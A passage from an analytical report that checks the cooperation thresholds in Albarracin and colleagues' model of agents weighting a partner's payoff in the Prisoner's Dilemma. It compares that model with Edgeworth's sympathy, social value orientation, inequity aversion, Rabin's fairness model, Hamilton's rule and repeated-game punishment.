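Albarracin and colleagues also derive a transition point λ*, which they define as the value of λ at which mutual cooperation rises fastest. Their derivation assumes two identical agents that choose independently and do not learn. Each agent has a forecast q₀ of its partner's cooperation if it cooperates itself and a forecast q₁ if it defects. The gain from cooperating is then A + Bλ, where:

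A = q₀R + (1 − q₀)S − q₁T − (1 − q₁)P

B = (T − S)(1 − q₀ + q₁)

A is the gain for an agent with no concern (λ = 0), and B is how much the gain rises as λ goes from 0 to 1. With q₀ = 0.881 and q₁ = 0.998, A is about −2.348 and B is about 5.584, so the agent is indifferent at λ = −A/B ≈ 0.420.

If each agent cooperates with probability x = σ(β(A + Bλ)), both cooperate with probability x². The slope of x² is proportional to x²(1 − x), which is largest at x = 2/3. An agent cooperates with probability 2/3 when β(A + Bλ) equals ln 2, so:

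λ* = (ln 2/β − A)/B

At β = 4, λ* is 0.451. This is higher than the indifference point because mutual cooperation requires both agents to cooperate. Both cooperate in only a quarter of rounds when each is indifferent, and in four ninths at λ*.

The weak point of the derivation is its use of a different forecast for each of the agent's options. The players move at the same time, so the partner can't respond to the agent's current move, yet the formula keeps the default forecast's tilt towards defection. An agent that used the same forecast for both options would be indifferent at (1 + p)/5, which is never above 0.4. The formula also predicts less cooperation than the simulations without partner inference produced, with 0.15 instead of 0.285 at λ = 0.4 and 0.73 instead of 0.829 at λ = 0.5. So λ* is probably too high as an estimate for these agents, though only by a few hundredths.

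### Why the reported thresholds differ

The two versions of the paper give several other thresholds. In the revised version, one set of simulations holds the partner's concern fixed while varying the agent's own, and mutual cooperation passes one half near λᵢ = 0.20. In another set, with the partner's concern fixed at 0.7, mutual cooperation passes one half near 0.40. The first version put the steepest change for pairs with equal concern near 0.24.

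Albarracin and colleagues explain in the revision that the boundary is "path-dependent" because each agent has its own λ, and where cooperation begins depends on whether one varies both together or only one. This is true, and a good reason not to compare a fixed-partner threshold directly with λ*. But it can't explain why two fixed-partner thresholds differ by a factor of two. The partner's concern affects the agent's gain only through the forecast p, and a partner with a λ of 0.5 or more already cooperates nearly all the time.

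The formula (1 + p)/5 suggests a simpler explanation. It gives 0.2 for an agent that expects its partner to defect and 0.4 for one that expects its partner to cooperate. An agent certain that its partner will cooperate would cooperate in 1.8%, 11.9% and 50% of rounds at λᵢ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These rates are close to the 1.8%, 11.7% and 46.9% simulated with the partner at 0.7 and no learning. The simulations that cross 50% cooperation near 0.20 fit an agent that is nearly certain its partner will defect, even though the partner cooperates.

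The first version's results for equal concern fit the same mistaken expectation. It reported mutual cooperation of 0.255, 0.782 and 0.970 at λ = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. For two agents with p = 0, the formula gives the square of σ(4(5λ − 1)), which is 0.250, 0.776 and 0.964 at those values of λ. Setting q₀ = q₁ = 0 in the formula for λ* gives 0.235, which accounts for the reported 0.24. These calculations are again this report's own, and Albarracin and colleagues do not describe the change between versions in this way.

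The first version's equations show where p = 0 could have come from. The default forecast scored the partner's options only by the partner's own payoff, which makes defection dominant. At a precision of 4, the agent would give the partner at most a 1.8% chance of cooperating. Two agents with λ = 0.3 therefore cooperated mutually in 78% of rounds while each was almost certain that the other would defect. Much of the cooperation at low λ in the first version came from agents being charitable to a partner they wrongly expected to defect. In the revised simulations, agents with the same λ cooperate mutually in 19.5% of rounds if they learn about each other and in 1.5% if they don't.

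| Result | Reported λ | Forecast that fits | Calculated λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed partner, mutual cooperation passes one half | about 0.20 | p near 0 | 0.20 |
| Fixed partner at 0.7, mutual cooperation passes one half | about 0.40 | p near 1 | 0.40 |
| Equal concern, steepest change, first version | about 0.24 | p = 0 | 0.235 |
| Equal concern, steepest change, revised version | 0.451 | 0.881 or 0.998, depending on the agent's move | 0.451 |

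The 0.4 threshold is more useful for designers who want cooperation to last, because the correct forecast in a cooperating pair is close to 1. They would also want a margin above it to allow for noise. With partner inference at a precision of 4, a shared λ of 0.4 produced mutual cooperation in only about half of rounds, and reaching 99% required a λ of 0.7.

The revised paper also varies the payoffs, in simplified runs without partner inference. The results for agents that look one round ahead are:

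| Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Threshold if partner defects | Threshold if partner cooperates | Mutual cooperation at λ = 0.3 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (3, 0, 5, 1) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weak temptation (3, 1, 4, 2) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| High temptation (5, 0, 8, 1) | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cooperation needs the least concern here in the game with the highest temptation. An agent that cooperates while its partner defects gives the partner a payoff of 8, and a caring agent counts that payoff in favor of cooperating. The weak-temptation game has no Chicken range because its two thresholds coincide at one third. The simulated figures again fit agents that expect defection (p near 0), so the advantage of the high-temptation game is probably exaggerated. With correct forecasts, its threshold for lasting cooperation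 would be 0.375, only slightly below the standard game's 0.40.

Albarracin and colleagues point out that the standard game at λ = 0.3 and the weak-temptation game at λ = 0.5 give the same figure, 0.78. The figures match because, under the formulas, cooperating with a defector brings a gain of exactly 0.5 in both cases.

### Recovery after a stray defection

Because choices are noisy, even agents that strongly prefer cooperation sometimes defect. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, pairs with λ = 0.7 quickly returned to mutual cooperation after a defection. Pairs with λ = 0.1 stayed in mutual defection, and when one agent had λ = 0.9 and the other had λ = 0.1, their moves remained out of step. In the first version of their paper, they compared the recovery to apology and forgiveness.

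That comparison overstates what the model contains, because neither agent has to forgive anything. The defection hardly affects what either does next. At λ = 0.7, the gain from cooperating is 2.5 − p, which is at least 1.5 whatever the agent whose partner slipped now believes about that partner. At a precision of 4, it therefore cooperates in the next round with a probability of at least 99.75%. The agent that slipped also returns to cooperation, because noise rarely produces two slips in a row. Two players of tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's last move, would instead take turns defecting until another error interrupted the pattern.

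Slips are also rare. If both agents cooperate in 99.1% of rounds, a 100-round game contains about one slip. Single games therefore offer few chances to observe recovery, though the averages over many runs suggest the same conclusion.

Pairs with little concern are just as insensitive to past rounds, and they fail to recover from defection because they prefer to defect. At λ = 0.1, the gain from cooperating is −0.5 − p, so each agent cooperates in at most 12% of rounds, whatever happened earlier.

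The partner's behaviour matters most in the Chicken range, where an agent responds to defection by becoming more likely to cooperate instead of retaliating. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.3 sees its partner defect and lowers its forecast of the partner's chance of cooperating from 0.9 to 0.6. The agent's gain from cooperating rises from −0.4 to −0.1, and its own chance of cooperating rises from about 17% to 40%.

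### Variability near the boundary

When the agent's concern is close to the threshold, frequent defections interrupt stretches of cooperation. Albarracin and colleagues measured this with the share of mutual cooperation in a moving window of five rounds. The standard deviation of that share across runs peaked at 0.215 near the threshold and fell as cooperation became reliable. The first version described this boundary as a region where small disturbances can push a pair from one stable pattern of play into another.

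Independent random rounds would produce the same peak. If mutual cooperation has a probability of one half in each round, its share over five rounds has a standard deviation of √(0.25/5), or 0.22. The spread between whole games is also close to what independent rounds would give. In the first version, with the partner at 0.5 and the agent at λᵢ = 0.20, mutual cooperation averaged 44.3% over 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.052 between runs, compared with 0.050 for independent rounds. At λᵢ = 0.40, both values are 0.014.

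In the first version, permutation tests showed significantly higher variability near the boundary than farther away (p = 0.004 for the moving window). Independent coin flips would also produce this result, because their variance is largest at a probability of one half. Showing that pairs get stuck in one pattern and then switch to another would require measuring how long the patterns last. Albarracin and colleagues say in the revision that stronger claims would need measurements of relaxation times and switching rates.

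### Whether it is a phase transition

A steep rise with high variability around it resembles a phase transition in physics, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation at a critical temperature. The comparison is natural because a noisy choice between two actions has the same mathematical form as a particle's spin pointing up or down in a magnetic field. The gain from cooperating corresponds to the field, and the precision β corresponds to inverse temperature.

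Albarracin and colleagues conclude that the resemblance to a phase transition is only partial. At any finite precision the logistic function is smooth, so cooperation has no point at which it jumps or changes slope abruptly. A true phase transition also requires a very large number of interacting parts, and this system has two.

They tested the idea with the Binder cumulant, a statistic that physicists use to locate phase transitions in simulations. Each round counts as +1 if both agents cooperate and −1 otherwise, and m is the average over a run. The cumulant is:

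U₄ = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²)

The angle brackets mean an average over runs. If all runs end with about the same m, well away from zero, U₄ is 2/3. If m follows a bell curve centered on zero, U₄ is 0. At a genuine continuous transition, the U₄ curves for systems of different sizes cross near a common value between 0 and 2/3.

The test used 30 runs for each value of λ, at a precision of 4 and without partner inference, with the length of the game standing in for the size of the system. U₄ stayed at 2/3 except in a narrow dip around the transition:

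| Rounds per game | λ at the dip | Lowest U₄ |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.425 | 0.17 |
| 350 | 0.425 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.450 | 0.55 |

The dip became shallower as the games grew longer, which Albarracin and colleagues take as evidence of a smooth crossover. Averaging over more rounds explains the pattern well. The value of m is near zero when both agents cooperate in about half of the rounds, which happens at λ = 0.436 according to the calculation for agents without partner inference. In longer games, m varies less between runs, so U₄ departs from 2/3 over a smaller range of λ. Albarracin and colleagues also describe the dip as approaching λ*, but the evidence is weak because the dip moved by only one step of 0.025 across three game lengths.

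With many players, the same kind of concern can produce real phase transitions. Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), in *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, placed players on a square grid, where each played against its four nearest neighbours and weighted their payoffs against its own, as in Albarracin and colleagues' model. When the transformed game is Chicken, cooperators and defectors settle into a chessboard pattern. As the payoffs move out of this range, the pattern disappears at a critical point, where the fluctuations and the distance over which players' choices are correlated grow without limit as the grid gets larger. They measured this on grids more than 4,000 players wide.

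The payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, converted to their scale, give the same two thresholds when there is no noise. A defector surrounded by cooperators switches to cooperation if λ is above 0.4, and a cooperator surrounded by defectors switches to defection if λ is below 0.2.

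## Altruism and fairness in game theory

Weighting another player's payoff is a much older idea than active inference. The economist Edgeworth (1881), in *Mathematical Psychics*, imagined two people negotiating a contract who have some sympathy with each other's interests. Each would then try to maximise:

own utility + s × the other's utility

Edgeworth called s the "coefficient of effective sympathy" and gave each party its own. (He wrote it as λ, which stands for a different quantity here.) He thought this sympathy already existed in domestic contracts and might one day exist in political ones. As the coefficients rise, the range of settlements the two parties might reach narrows towards the one with the greatest total utility.

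Dividing Edgeworth's sum by 1 + s gives the weighted blend in Albarracin and colleagues' model, with λ = s/(1 + s). Someone who values the other's utility two thirds as much as their own has s = 2/3 and λ = 0.4. Albarracin and colleagues show that the two forms differ only in precision. An agent that maximises Edgeworth's sum with s = 1 and a precision of 4 behaves exactly like one with λ = 0.5 and a precision of 8.

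Any such sum assumes that one can compare two people's utilities, which Edgeworth's contemporary Jevons denied. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, reply that people who give gifts or bargain generously are not making a scientific claim about other minds. They also argue that Edgeworth expected sympathy to be returned, citing the words "of course" in his description of the second party. These words seem to be weak evidence for that reading. In context they only rule out sympathy "while rushing to self-gratification", and nothing in the formula makes one coefficient depend on the other.

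In a simulation, the designer decides how the two players' payoffs compare by writing them in the same unit, and this choice affects when the agent cooperates. If each of the partner's points were worth half as much as one of the agent's, the λ needed for the agent to cooperate with a cooperator would rise from 0.40 to 0.57.

### Measuring the weight people give to others

Psychologists call this weight social value orientation. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, measure it by asking people to divide money between themselves and a stranger in six ways. In one item, for example, the participant chooses a point on a line from 100 for themselves and 50 for the other to 50 for themselves and 100 for the other. The score is an angle:

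angle = arctan( (average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50) )

Murphy and colleagues call people who score above 57.15° altruistic, those between 22.45° and 57.15° prosocial, those between −12.04° and 22.45° individualistic, and those below −12.04° competitive. They tested the measure alongside two older ones on 56 people recruited at a European university. Averaged over the three measures, about 59% were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. When 46 people took the new measure again a week later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.915.

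The angle can't be converted into a precise λ, although both describe a trade-off between oneself and another person. The options in each item lie on a straight line, so someone who maximises a weighted sum will nearly always choose one of its ends. On the six items, anyone with λ between 0 and about 0.29 scores 7.8°, and anyone with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 scores 37.1°. Someone who scores 37.1° could therefore be above or below the cooperation threshold of 0.4.

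Scores in a larger sample do cluster near these two values. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality traits*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) followed 1,009 Americans recruited online, 397 of whom took part in the last of six waves four years later. The average angle was 23.86°, but scores peaked near 10° and 35°, so relatively few people scored close to the average. The rank correlation between people's first and later scores was 0.79 after a week, 0.64 after two years and 0.58 after four.

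Frei and colleagues also had participants play a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 60, 0, 100 and 20 points, which are 20 times the payoffs used here. Participants' choices in the game were considerably less stable over time than their angles. A fixed λ therefore approximates someone's general orientation fairly well, but it is less accurate for their choices in a particular game.

Competitive people put a negative weight on the other player's payoff, and a λ between 0 and 1 can't represent this. Albarracin and colleagues tested negative weights in separate simulations. Both agents defected in 100.0% of rounds when the pair was spiteful, compared with 99.9% when the pair was purely self-interested. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor test of spite because self-interest already leads to defection.

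### The selfishness level of a game

Computer scientists and economists have used several versions of this altruism coefficient. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, compare four and show how to convert between them. One of the four is the same as the λ blend when there are two players. In the version they use, each player receives their own payoff plus α times the sum of all players' payoffs, including their own.

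Apt and Schäfer then define the selfishness level of a game as the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest total welfare is also a Nash equilibrium, so that no player has a reason to leave it. They consider only equilibria in which nobody randomises. To find the selfishness level, they divide what a player would gain by deviating from that outcome by what the group would lose, a ratio they call the appeal factor of the deviation.

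With payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, mutual cooperation has the highest total, 6. A player who defects from it gains 2, and the total falls from 6 to 5, so the group loses 1. The selfishness level is 2/1 = 2. At α = 2, a player gets 3 + 2 × 6 = 15 by cooperating and 5 + 2 × 5 = 15 by defecting, and is indifferent. The conversion to the λ blend is:

λ = α / (1 + 2α)

For α = 2 this gives 0.4, the threshold for cooperating with a cooperator. The level is high because a lone defector mostly takes payoff from their partner and barely reduces the total. In the high-temptation game with payoffs 5, 0, 8 and 1, a lone defector gains 3 but lowers the group's total by 2, so the level is only 1.5 and λ is 0.375.

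Players whose concern for each other reaches a game's selfishness level may still fail to cooperate, because the level only requires the best outcome to be one of the equilibria. In the earlier example with R at 4 and P at 2, the level is 1/3, or λ = 0.2. Between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4, the game is a Stag Hunt, and two players who each expect the other to defect will both defect.

The level also depends on the number of players. In a public goods game, each player can keep their money or put it in a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplies by c and divides equally among all n players. The level is (1 − c/n)/(c − 1). With c = 1.6, it is 1 for four players and 1.4 for ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of what they put in. Apt and Schäfer note that experimenters have found the same pattern, with more free riding in larger groups and less when the multiplier is higher.

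Some games have an infinite selfishness level. In Cournot competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. When the firms' joint profit is at its maximum, a firm that produces slightly more gains at the others' expense while barely reducing the joint profit. The appeal factor, the firm's gain divided by the loss in joint profit, therefore has no upper limit. With two firms, each would need a λ of 0.5, giving the other's profit the same weight as its own, to have no reason to produce more.

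### Disliking unequal outcomes

The λ blend counts a partner's gain as good even when the partner is already far ahead. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a different model in 1999, in which people dislike inequality, and usually dislike being behind more than being ahead. For two players, with x for the agent's payoff and y for the partner's, it is:

U = x − e × max(y − x, 0) − g × max(x − y, 0)

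Here e is the strength of envy and g the strength of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt assume that e is at least as large as g, and that g is at least 0 and less than 1.

When an inequity-averse agent is ahead, the formula reduces to (1 − g)x + gy, which is the λ blend with λ = g, so the agent is generous to a partner who has less. When the agent is behind, the formula becomes (1 + e)x − ey. The negative weight on the partner's payoff makes the agent spiteful toward a partner who has more.

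In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent with envy e and guilt g both equal to 0.6 cooperates if its partner does, because cooperating scores 3 and defecting scores 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2. The threshold for g is 0.4, the same as for λ, because a lone defector earns more than its partner. If the partner defects, cooperating scores 0 − 0.6 × 5 = −3 and defecting scores 1, so the agent defects. No amount of envy or guilt makes it cooperate with a known defector, whereas a λ above 0.2 is enough. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, an agent with λ = 0.6 earned 0.00 per round against a partner that always defected, while the partner earned 5.00.

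Inequity aversion can also make cooperation more attractive when the partner is more likely to cooperate, as most people would find natural. If the partner cooperates with probability p, the gain from cooperating is p(5e + 5g − 1) − 1 − 5e. The agent with e = g = 0.6 therefore cooperates when p is above 0.8. In the λ blend, a higher p always makes cooperation less attractive.

The models' predictions also differ for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 10 and the other accepts or refuses, with refusal leaving both with nothing. A responder with any λ between 0 and 1 accepts every positive offer, because accepting is better for both players. With e = 0.6, a responder refuses anything below about 2.7. People in experiments often refuse low offers, which is difficult to explain with a positive weight on the other's payoff.

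Someone who wants equality and someone who wants the largest total can score almost the same on the six items of Murphy and colleagues' test. Nine optional items distinguish these motives because the equal split is partway along each item's line of options, while the largest total is at one end.

### Answering kindness with kindness

Inequity aversion considers only the outcome, and not why the partner acted as they did. Matthew Rabin's model of 1993 makes a player's concern depend on the partner's intentions. Albarracin and colleagues mention it as akin to their approach, but it behaves very differently. The agent maximises:

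U = own payoff + k(partner) × (1 + k(own))

Each k measures how kind one player is to the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it is:

k = (what the other gets − midpoint) / (the most the other could get − the least)

The midpoint is halfway between the most and the least the player could give the other, given what the player expects the other to do. With the payoffs used here, cooperating always has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting always has a kindness of −1/2. For example, a player facing a cooperator can give them 3 or 0. The midpoint is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of (3 − 1.5)/3 = 1/2.

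A fairness equilibrium is a pair of choices in which each player maximises U and both players' beliefs are correct, including their beliefs about what the other expects. Mutual defection is always a fairness equilibrium. With the standard payoffs, defecting against a defector scores 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75, and cooperating with one scores 0 − 1/2 × 3/2 = −0.75.

In Rabin's model, mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium only if the stakes are low enough. At the standard payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator scores 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75 and defecting scores 5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5.25, so a player does better by defecting. Dividing every payoff by 5 changes the scores to 1.35 and 1.25, which makes cooperating the better choice. Returning kindness adds 0.5 more to the score than not returning it, whatever the size of the payoffs, so fairness matters less as the stakes rise. This makes the model harder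 to apply, because someone has to decide how many dollars a unit of kindness is worth. Neither λ nor the Fehr–Schmidt thresholds change when every payoff is multiplied by the same number.

The models differ most clearly when the partner has no choice. Suppose a rule forces the partner to cooperate. In Rabin's model, this cooperation is neither kind nor unkind, so k(partner) is 0 and the agent defects to get the larger payoff. The other two models depend only on the payoffs, so in them the agent responds to a forced cooperator as it would to a willing one.

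| The partner | λ = 0.6 | Inequity aversion, e = g = 0.6 | Rabin, payoffs divided by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is sure to defect | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| Chooses to cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Has to cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

(Levine's model of altruism that depends on the partner's own altruism comes between fixed concern and Rabin's approach.)

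### How people play

Public goods games test fixed concern for others well, because a player who puts a fixed weight λ on the others' combined payoff and 1 − λ on their own should ignore what the others contribute. With four players and a multiplier of c = 1.6, each unit contributed lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6 and raises the others' combined payoff by 1.2. Contributing is therefore better when 1.2λ > 0.6(1 − λ), which means λ > 1/3. This condition doesn't depend on the others' contributions, and apart from noise, such a player gives everything or nothing.

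In public goods games, most people's contributions depend on what others give. Experimenters often measure this within a single round by asking participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. In a meta-analysis, Thöni and Volk classified 61.3% of people as conditional cooperators and 19.2% as free riders. This favours models like Fehr and Schmidt's or Rabin's over a fixed λ, although some researchers attribute part of the cooperation in these games to participants misunderstanding the rules.

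In repeated public good games, average contributions usually start well above zero and then decline. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Linear Public Good Games* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) studies this pattern using 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. In the first round, 14.0% contributed at most a tenth of their money and 27.6% contributed at least nine tenths. The paper labels the remaining 58.4% conditional cooperators, but we can't tell from a single contribution whether someone is responding to others.

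Hausladen and colleagues then grouped players by the shape of their contributions over time, using a method that matches similar patterns even when they occur in different rounds. For each group, they inferred the hidden rewards that would make the players' choices look sensible, and allowed players to switch between two sets of rewards, one cooperative and one not. In the 10-round games they found six groups:

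- persistent free riders
- players who contributed heavily whatever their group did
- players who contributed heavily while their group did too
- players who cooperated almost fully, then abruptly stopped for good
- players whose contributions declined gradually towards the end
- "Switchers", who moved back and forth between cooperating and defecting

Switchers made up 21.4% of all participants. Earlier studies had put between 18.5% and 32% of players in leftover categories such as "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues argue that many of these people have real but changeable intentions. They recommend patience with brief defections, since Switchers often return to cooperating.

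The evidence for changing intentions is not very strong. Switchers changed their inferred intention in 39% to 48% of rounds, their choices in one round barely predicted their choices in the next, and they responded only weakly to others (a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for everyone else). People choosing more or less at random would look the same, as would people with a fixed λ close to the threshold and some noise in their choices. Switchers were 41% of players in the 7-round games and none in the 30-round games. People may settle on a strategy as they gain experience, but the data for different game lengths come from different experiments, so length may not be the cause. The groups also overlap, with 26.9% of players in the 10-round games closer to another group than to their own.

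The players who stop cooperating for good are a clearer problem for fixed concern. They stop at any point in the game, which suggests that they are reacting to something rather than planning for the last round. An agent with a constant λ has no reason to stop like this in a public goods game.

### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a well-known formula that resembles the λ blend. Hamilton's rule, from 1964, holds that natural selection favours a gene for helping others when:

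r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper and b is the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring. The relatedness between helper and recipient, r, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

An agent with concern λ helps when λb > (1 − λ)c. Dividing by 1 − λ gives [λ/(1 − λ)] × b > c, so λ/(1 − λ), Edgeworth's s, replaces r. Treating a partner like a full sibling corresponds to λ = 1/3, which is in the Chicken range for the standard payoffs. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to r = 1, the value for an identical twin. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, the agents with λ = 0.6 or 0.7 value their partner more than themselves, which no degree of kinship corresponds to.

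The match is only formal. λ describes how an agent chooses, and its designer can count anything as a payoff. Hamilton's rule describes which genes become more common, even in organisms that make no choices and have no concern for anyone. Relatedness is also a statistical fact about how likely two individuals are to share a gene, compared with the population as a whole, rather than a preference that either could hold more or less strongly.

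The two can give different answers even in the same game. Suppose a few cooperators appear in a population of defectors, and interactions between relatives are common enough that each cooperator meets another cooperator with probability r and a defector otherwise. Cooperators earn 3r on average and defectors about 1, so cooperation spreads if r is above 1/3. Converting the lower λ threshold of 0.2 gives 1/4 instead. In a population of cooperators, rare defectors earn r + 5(1 − r), which is less than 3 when r is above 1/2, whereas converting the upper threshold of 0.4 gives 2/3. The answers differ because the effect of cooperating on each player's payoff depends on what the partner does. With the weak-temptation payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 2, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2, and both calculations give 1/2.

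## Planning ahead, reciprocity and enforcement

Two players who care nothing for each other can still cooperate if they expect to meet again. The usual reason, given by Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Decision-Making in Repeated Games*, is that a player who keeps defecting risks retaliation, which lowers its total payoff over the whole game. Whether this risk is enough to sustain cooperation depends on how much the players value later rounds, whether they know when the game ends, and whether they would carry out the retaliation.

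### Tit-for-tat

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Each program played every other program. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit-for-tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod published the result and ran a second, larger tournament, which tit-for-tat also won.

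Tit-for-tat can never score more than its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It won on total score because it got many partners to cooperate and lost little to the others. The result also depended on which programs took part. If all the other programs were unconditional defectors, tit-for-tat would come last, because it would cooperate with each of them in the first round.

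### How much patience cooperation takes

Suppose a player values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. (A δ of 0.9 can also describe a player who doesn't discount at all, in a game with a 90% chance of another round each time.)

The harshest response to a defection is to defect forever. A player who defects against a partner with this strategy gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, whereas a player who cooperates gets 3 every time. Cooperating is at least as good when:

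3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

This gives δ ≥ 1/2. The next round has to count at least half as much as the present one.

Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit because it returns to cooperation once the other player cooperates. A player can defect, cooperate during one round of retaliation, and then defect again. This gives the player 5 and 0 in alternate rounds instead of 3 every round, so cooperating is at least as good when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, or δ ≥ 2/3.

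A threat is credible if carrying it out would be in the player's interest when the time came. Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is also not credible among patient players. After a single defection, the injured player can retaliate, which starts alternating payoffs of 5 and 0, or overlook the defection and return to 3 every round. Overlooking it pays more when δ is above 2/3, so players patient enough to be deterred by tit-for-tat would not want to retaliate. The threat of permanent mutual defection is credible because neither player can gain by being the only one to cooperate.

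The folk theorem generalises these results. In its basic form, it holds that if players are patient enough, any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than they could guarantee themselves can be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can guarantee 1 by defecting, so mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium. So can an arrangement in which one player always cooperates and the other defects every third round, which gives the first player an average of 2 and the second about 3.67. Self-interested players can therefore sustain cooperation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will, because mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium.

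### A known last round

All this assumes there could always be another round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, a defection in that round can't be punished later, so both defect. Cooperating in round 99 then can't affect what happens in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98 and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, rules out cooperation when both players are self-interested and each knows that the other reasons this way.

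### Costly punishment

In larger groups, withholding cooperation hurts cooperators as well as the defector. A more precise method is to let players give up some of their own payoff to reduce a particular person's payoff.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a public goods game in which players can punish each other. Seven players have 20 tokens each, and contributions are multiplied by 1.6. If all seven are in the same group, each token contributed returns only about 0.23 to its contributor, so keeping all 20 tokens saves about 15.4. Players can then spend one token to take three from someone else. If each of the other six spends one token on a free rider, it loses 18 tokens, more than it saved by not contributing.

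Punishing someone lowers the punisher's own payoff, so a self-interested player would rather leave it to others and would not punish at all in a last round. Many people punish anyway. Özgür Gürerk and colleagues ran an experiment, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted, in which human participants chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided the group with sanctions at first, but by the final rounds 92.9% of participants were in it.

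An outside institution avoids this problem by punishing defectors itself, so no player has to carry out a threat. In the two-player game here, a fine of more than 2 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice even against a cooperator.

### Adding concern for the partner

With concern λ between two equally concerned players, mutual cooperation still scores 3 and mutual defection 1, but lone defection scores 5 − 5λ and lone cooperation 5λ. Putting these into the condition for permanent punishment gives:

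δ ≥ (2 − 5λ)/(4 − 5λ)

The patience needed to sustain cooperation falls from 1/2 at λ = 0 to 1/3 at λ = 0.2, because concern for others makes the first defection less tempting but leaves the punishment as bad as before. Tit-for-tat requires δ ≥ (2 − 5λ)/(3 − 5λ), a threshold that falls from 2/3 to 1/2 over the same range.

Concern also reduces the fine an institution needs. If the fine goes to neither player, it has to exceed (2 − 5λ)/(1 − λ), which is 2 for a self-interested player and about 0.71 at λ = 0.3.

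However, players who care about each other are less willing to punish. If a player gives up one token to take three from a partner, its score falls by 1 + 2λ, because it counts part of the partner's loss as its own. At λ = 0.3 the score falls by 1.6, compared with 1 for a player who doesn't care about its partner.

### When threats lose credibility

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark argued in 1988 that altruism can make cooperation harder to sustain in repeated dealings, such as those within a family, because altruists' threats are weaker. The Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs is convenient for testing this argument.

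Above λ = 0.2, a player who expects the partner to defect prefers to cooperate. Mutual defection is then no longer an equilibrium of the single round, so a threat to defect forever isn't credible. The players need another punishment. Between λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.4 there are two natural candidates, both equilibria of the single round, so carrying them out is in both players' interest.

The first is one-sided, because after a defection the offender must cooperate from then on while the injured player defects. The offender scores 5λ per round instead of 3 and accepts this because defecting back would score only 1. The patience needed is (2 − 5λ)/(5 − 10λ), which continues to fall as λ rises.

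The second treats both players alike. After a defection, each cooperates with probability 5λ − 1. As λ rises, the players fare better under this fallback, and the loss from being in it shrinks faster than the temptation to defect. The patience needed is 1/(4 − 5λ), which rises from 1/3 at λ = 0.2 towards 1/2 at λ = 0.4.

The table gives the lowest δ at which cooperation holds, as calculated for this report. The tit-for-tat column is based only on whether an agent gains by defecting first, not on whether the retaliation is credible.

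| λ of both players | Permanent mutual defection | Tit-for-tat | One-sided punishment | Random play by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.60 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | Not credible | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | Not credible | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Bernheim and Stark's concern is justified here if the players have only the even-handed fallback, but not if they can single out the offender. To do that, they must agree on who defected first, which they might dispute because at λ = 0.3 the punisher scores 3.5 a round and would rather punish than return to cooperating. Above λ = 0.4, the players don't need threats because cooperating is the better choice in every round.

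Moderate concern also changes what happens when players know which round is the last. Below λ = 0.2, backward induction works as before. At λ = 0.3, two players can cooperate through the second-to-last round and then each cooperate with probability one half in the last round, where they score 2.25 on average. A player who defects one round early gains 0.5 in that round. The other player then defects in the last round, and the early defector scores 1.5 there, 0.75 less than it would have. The loss exceeds the gain, so cooperation doesn't unravel, even though these players have too little concern to cooperate reliably in a single round.

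### Learning to cooperate without concern

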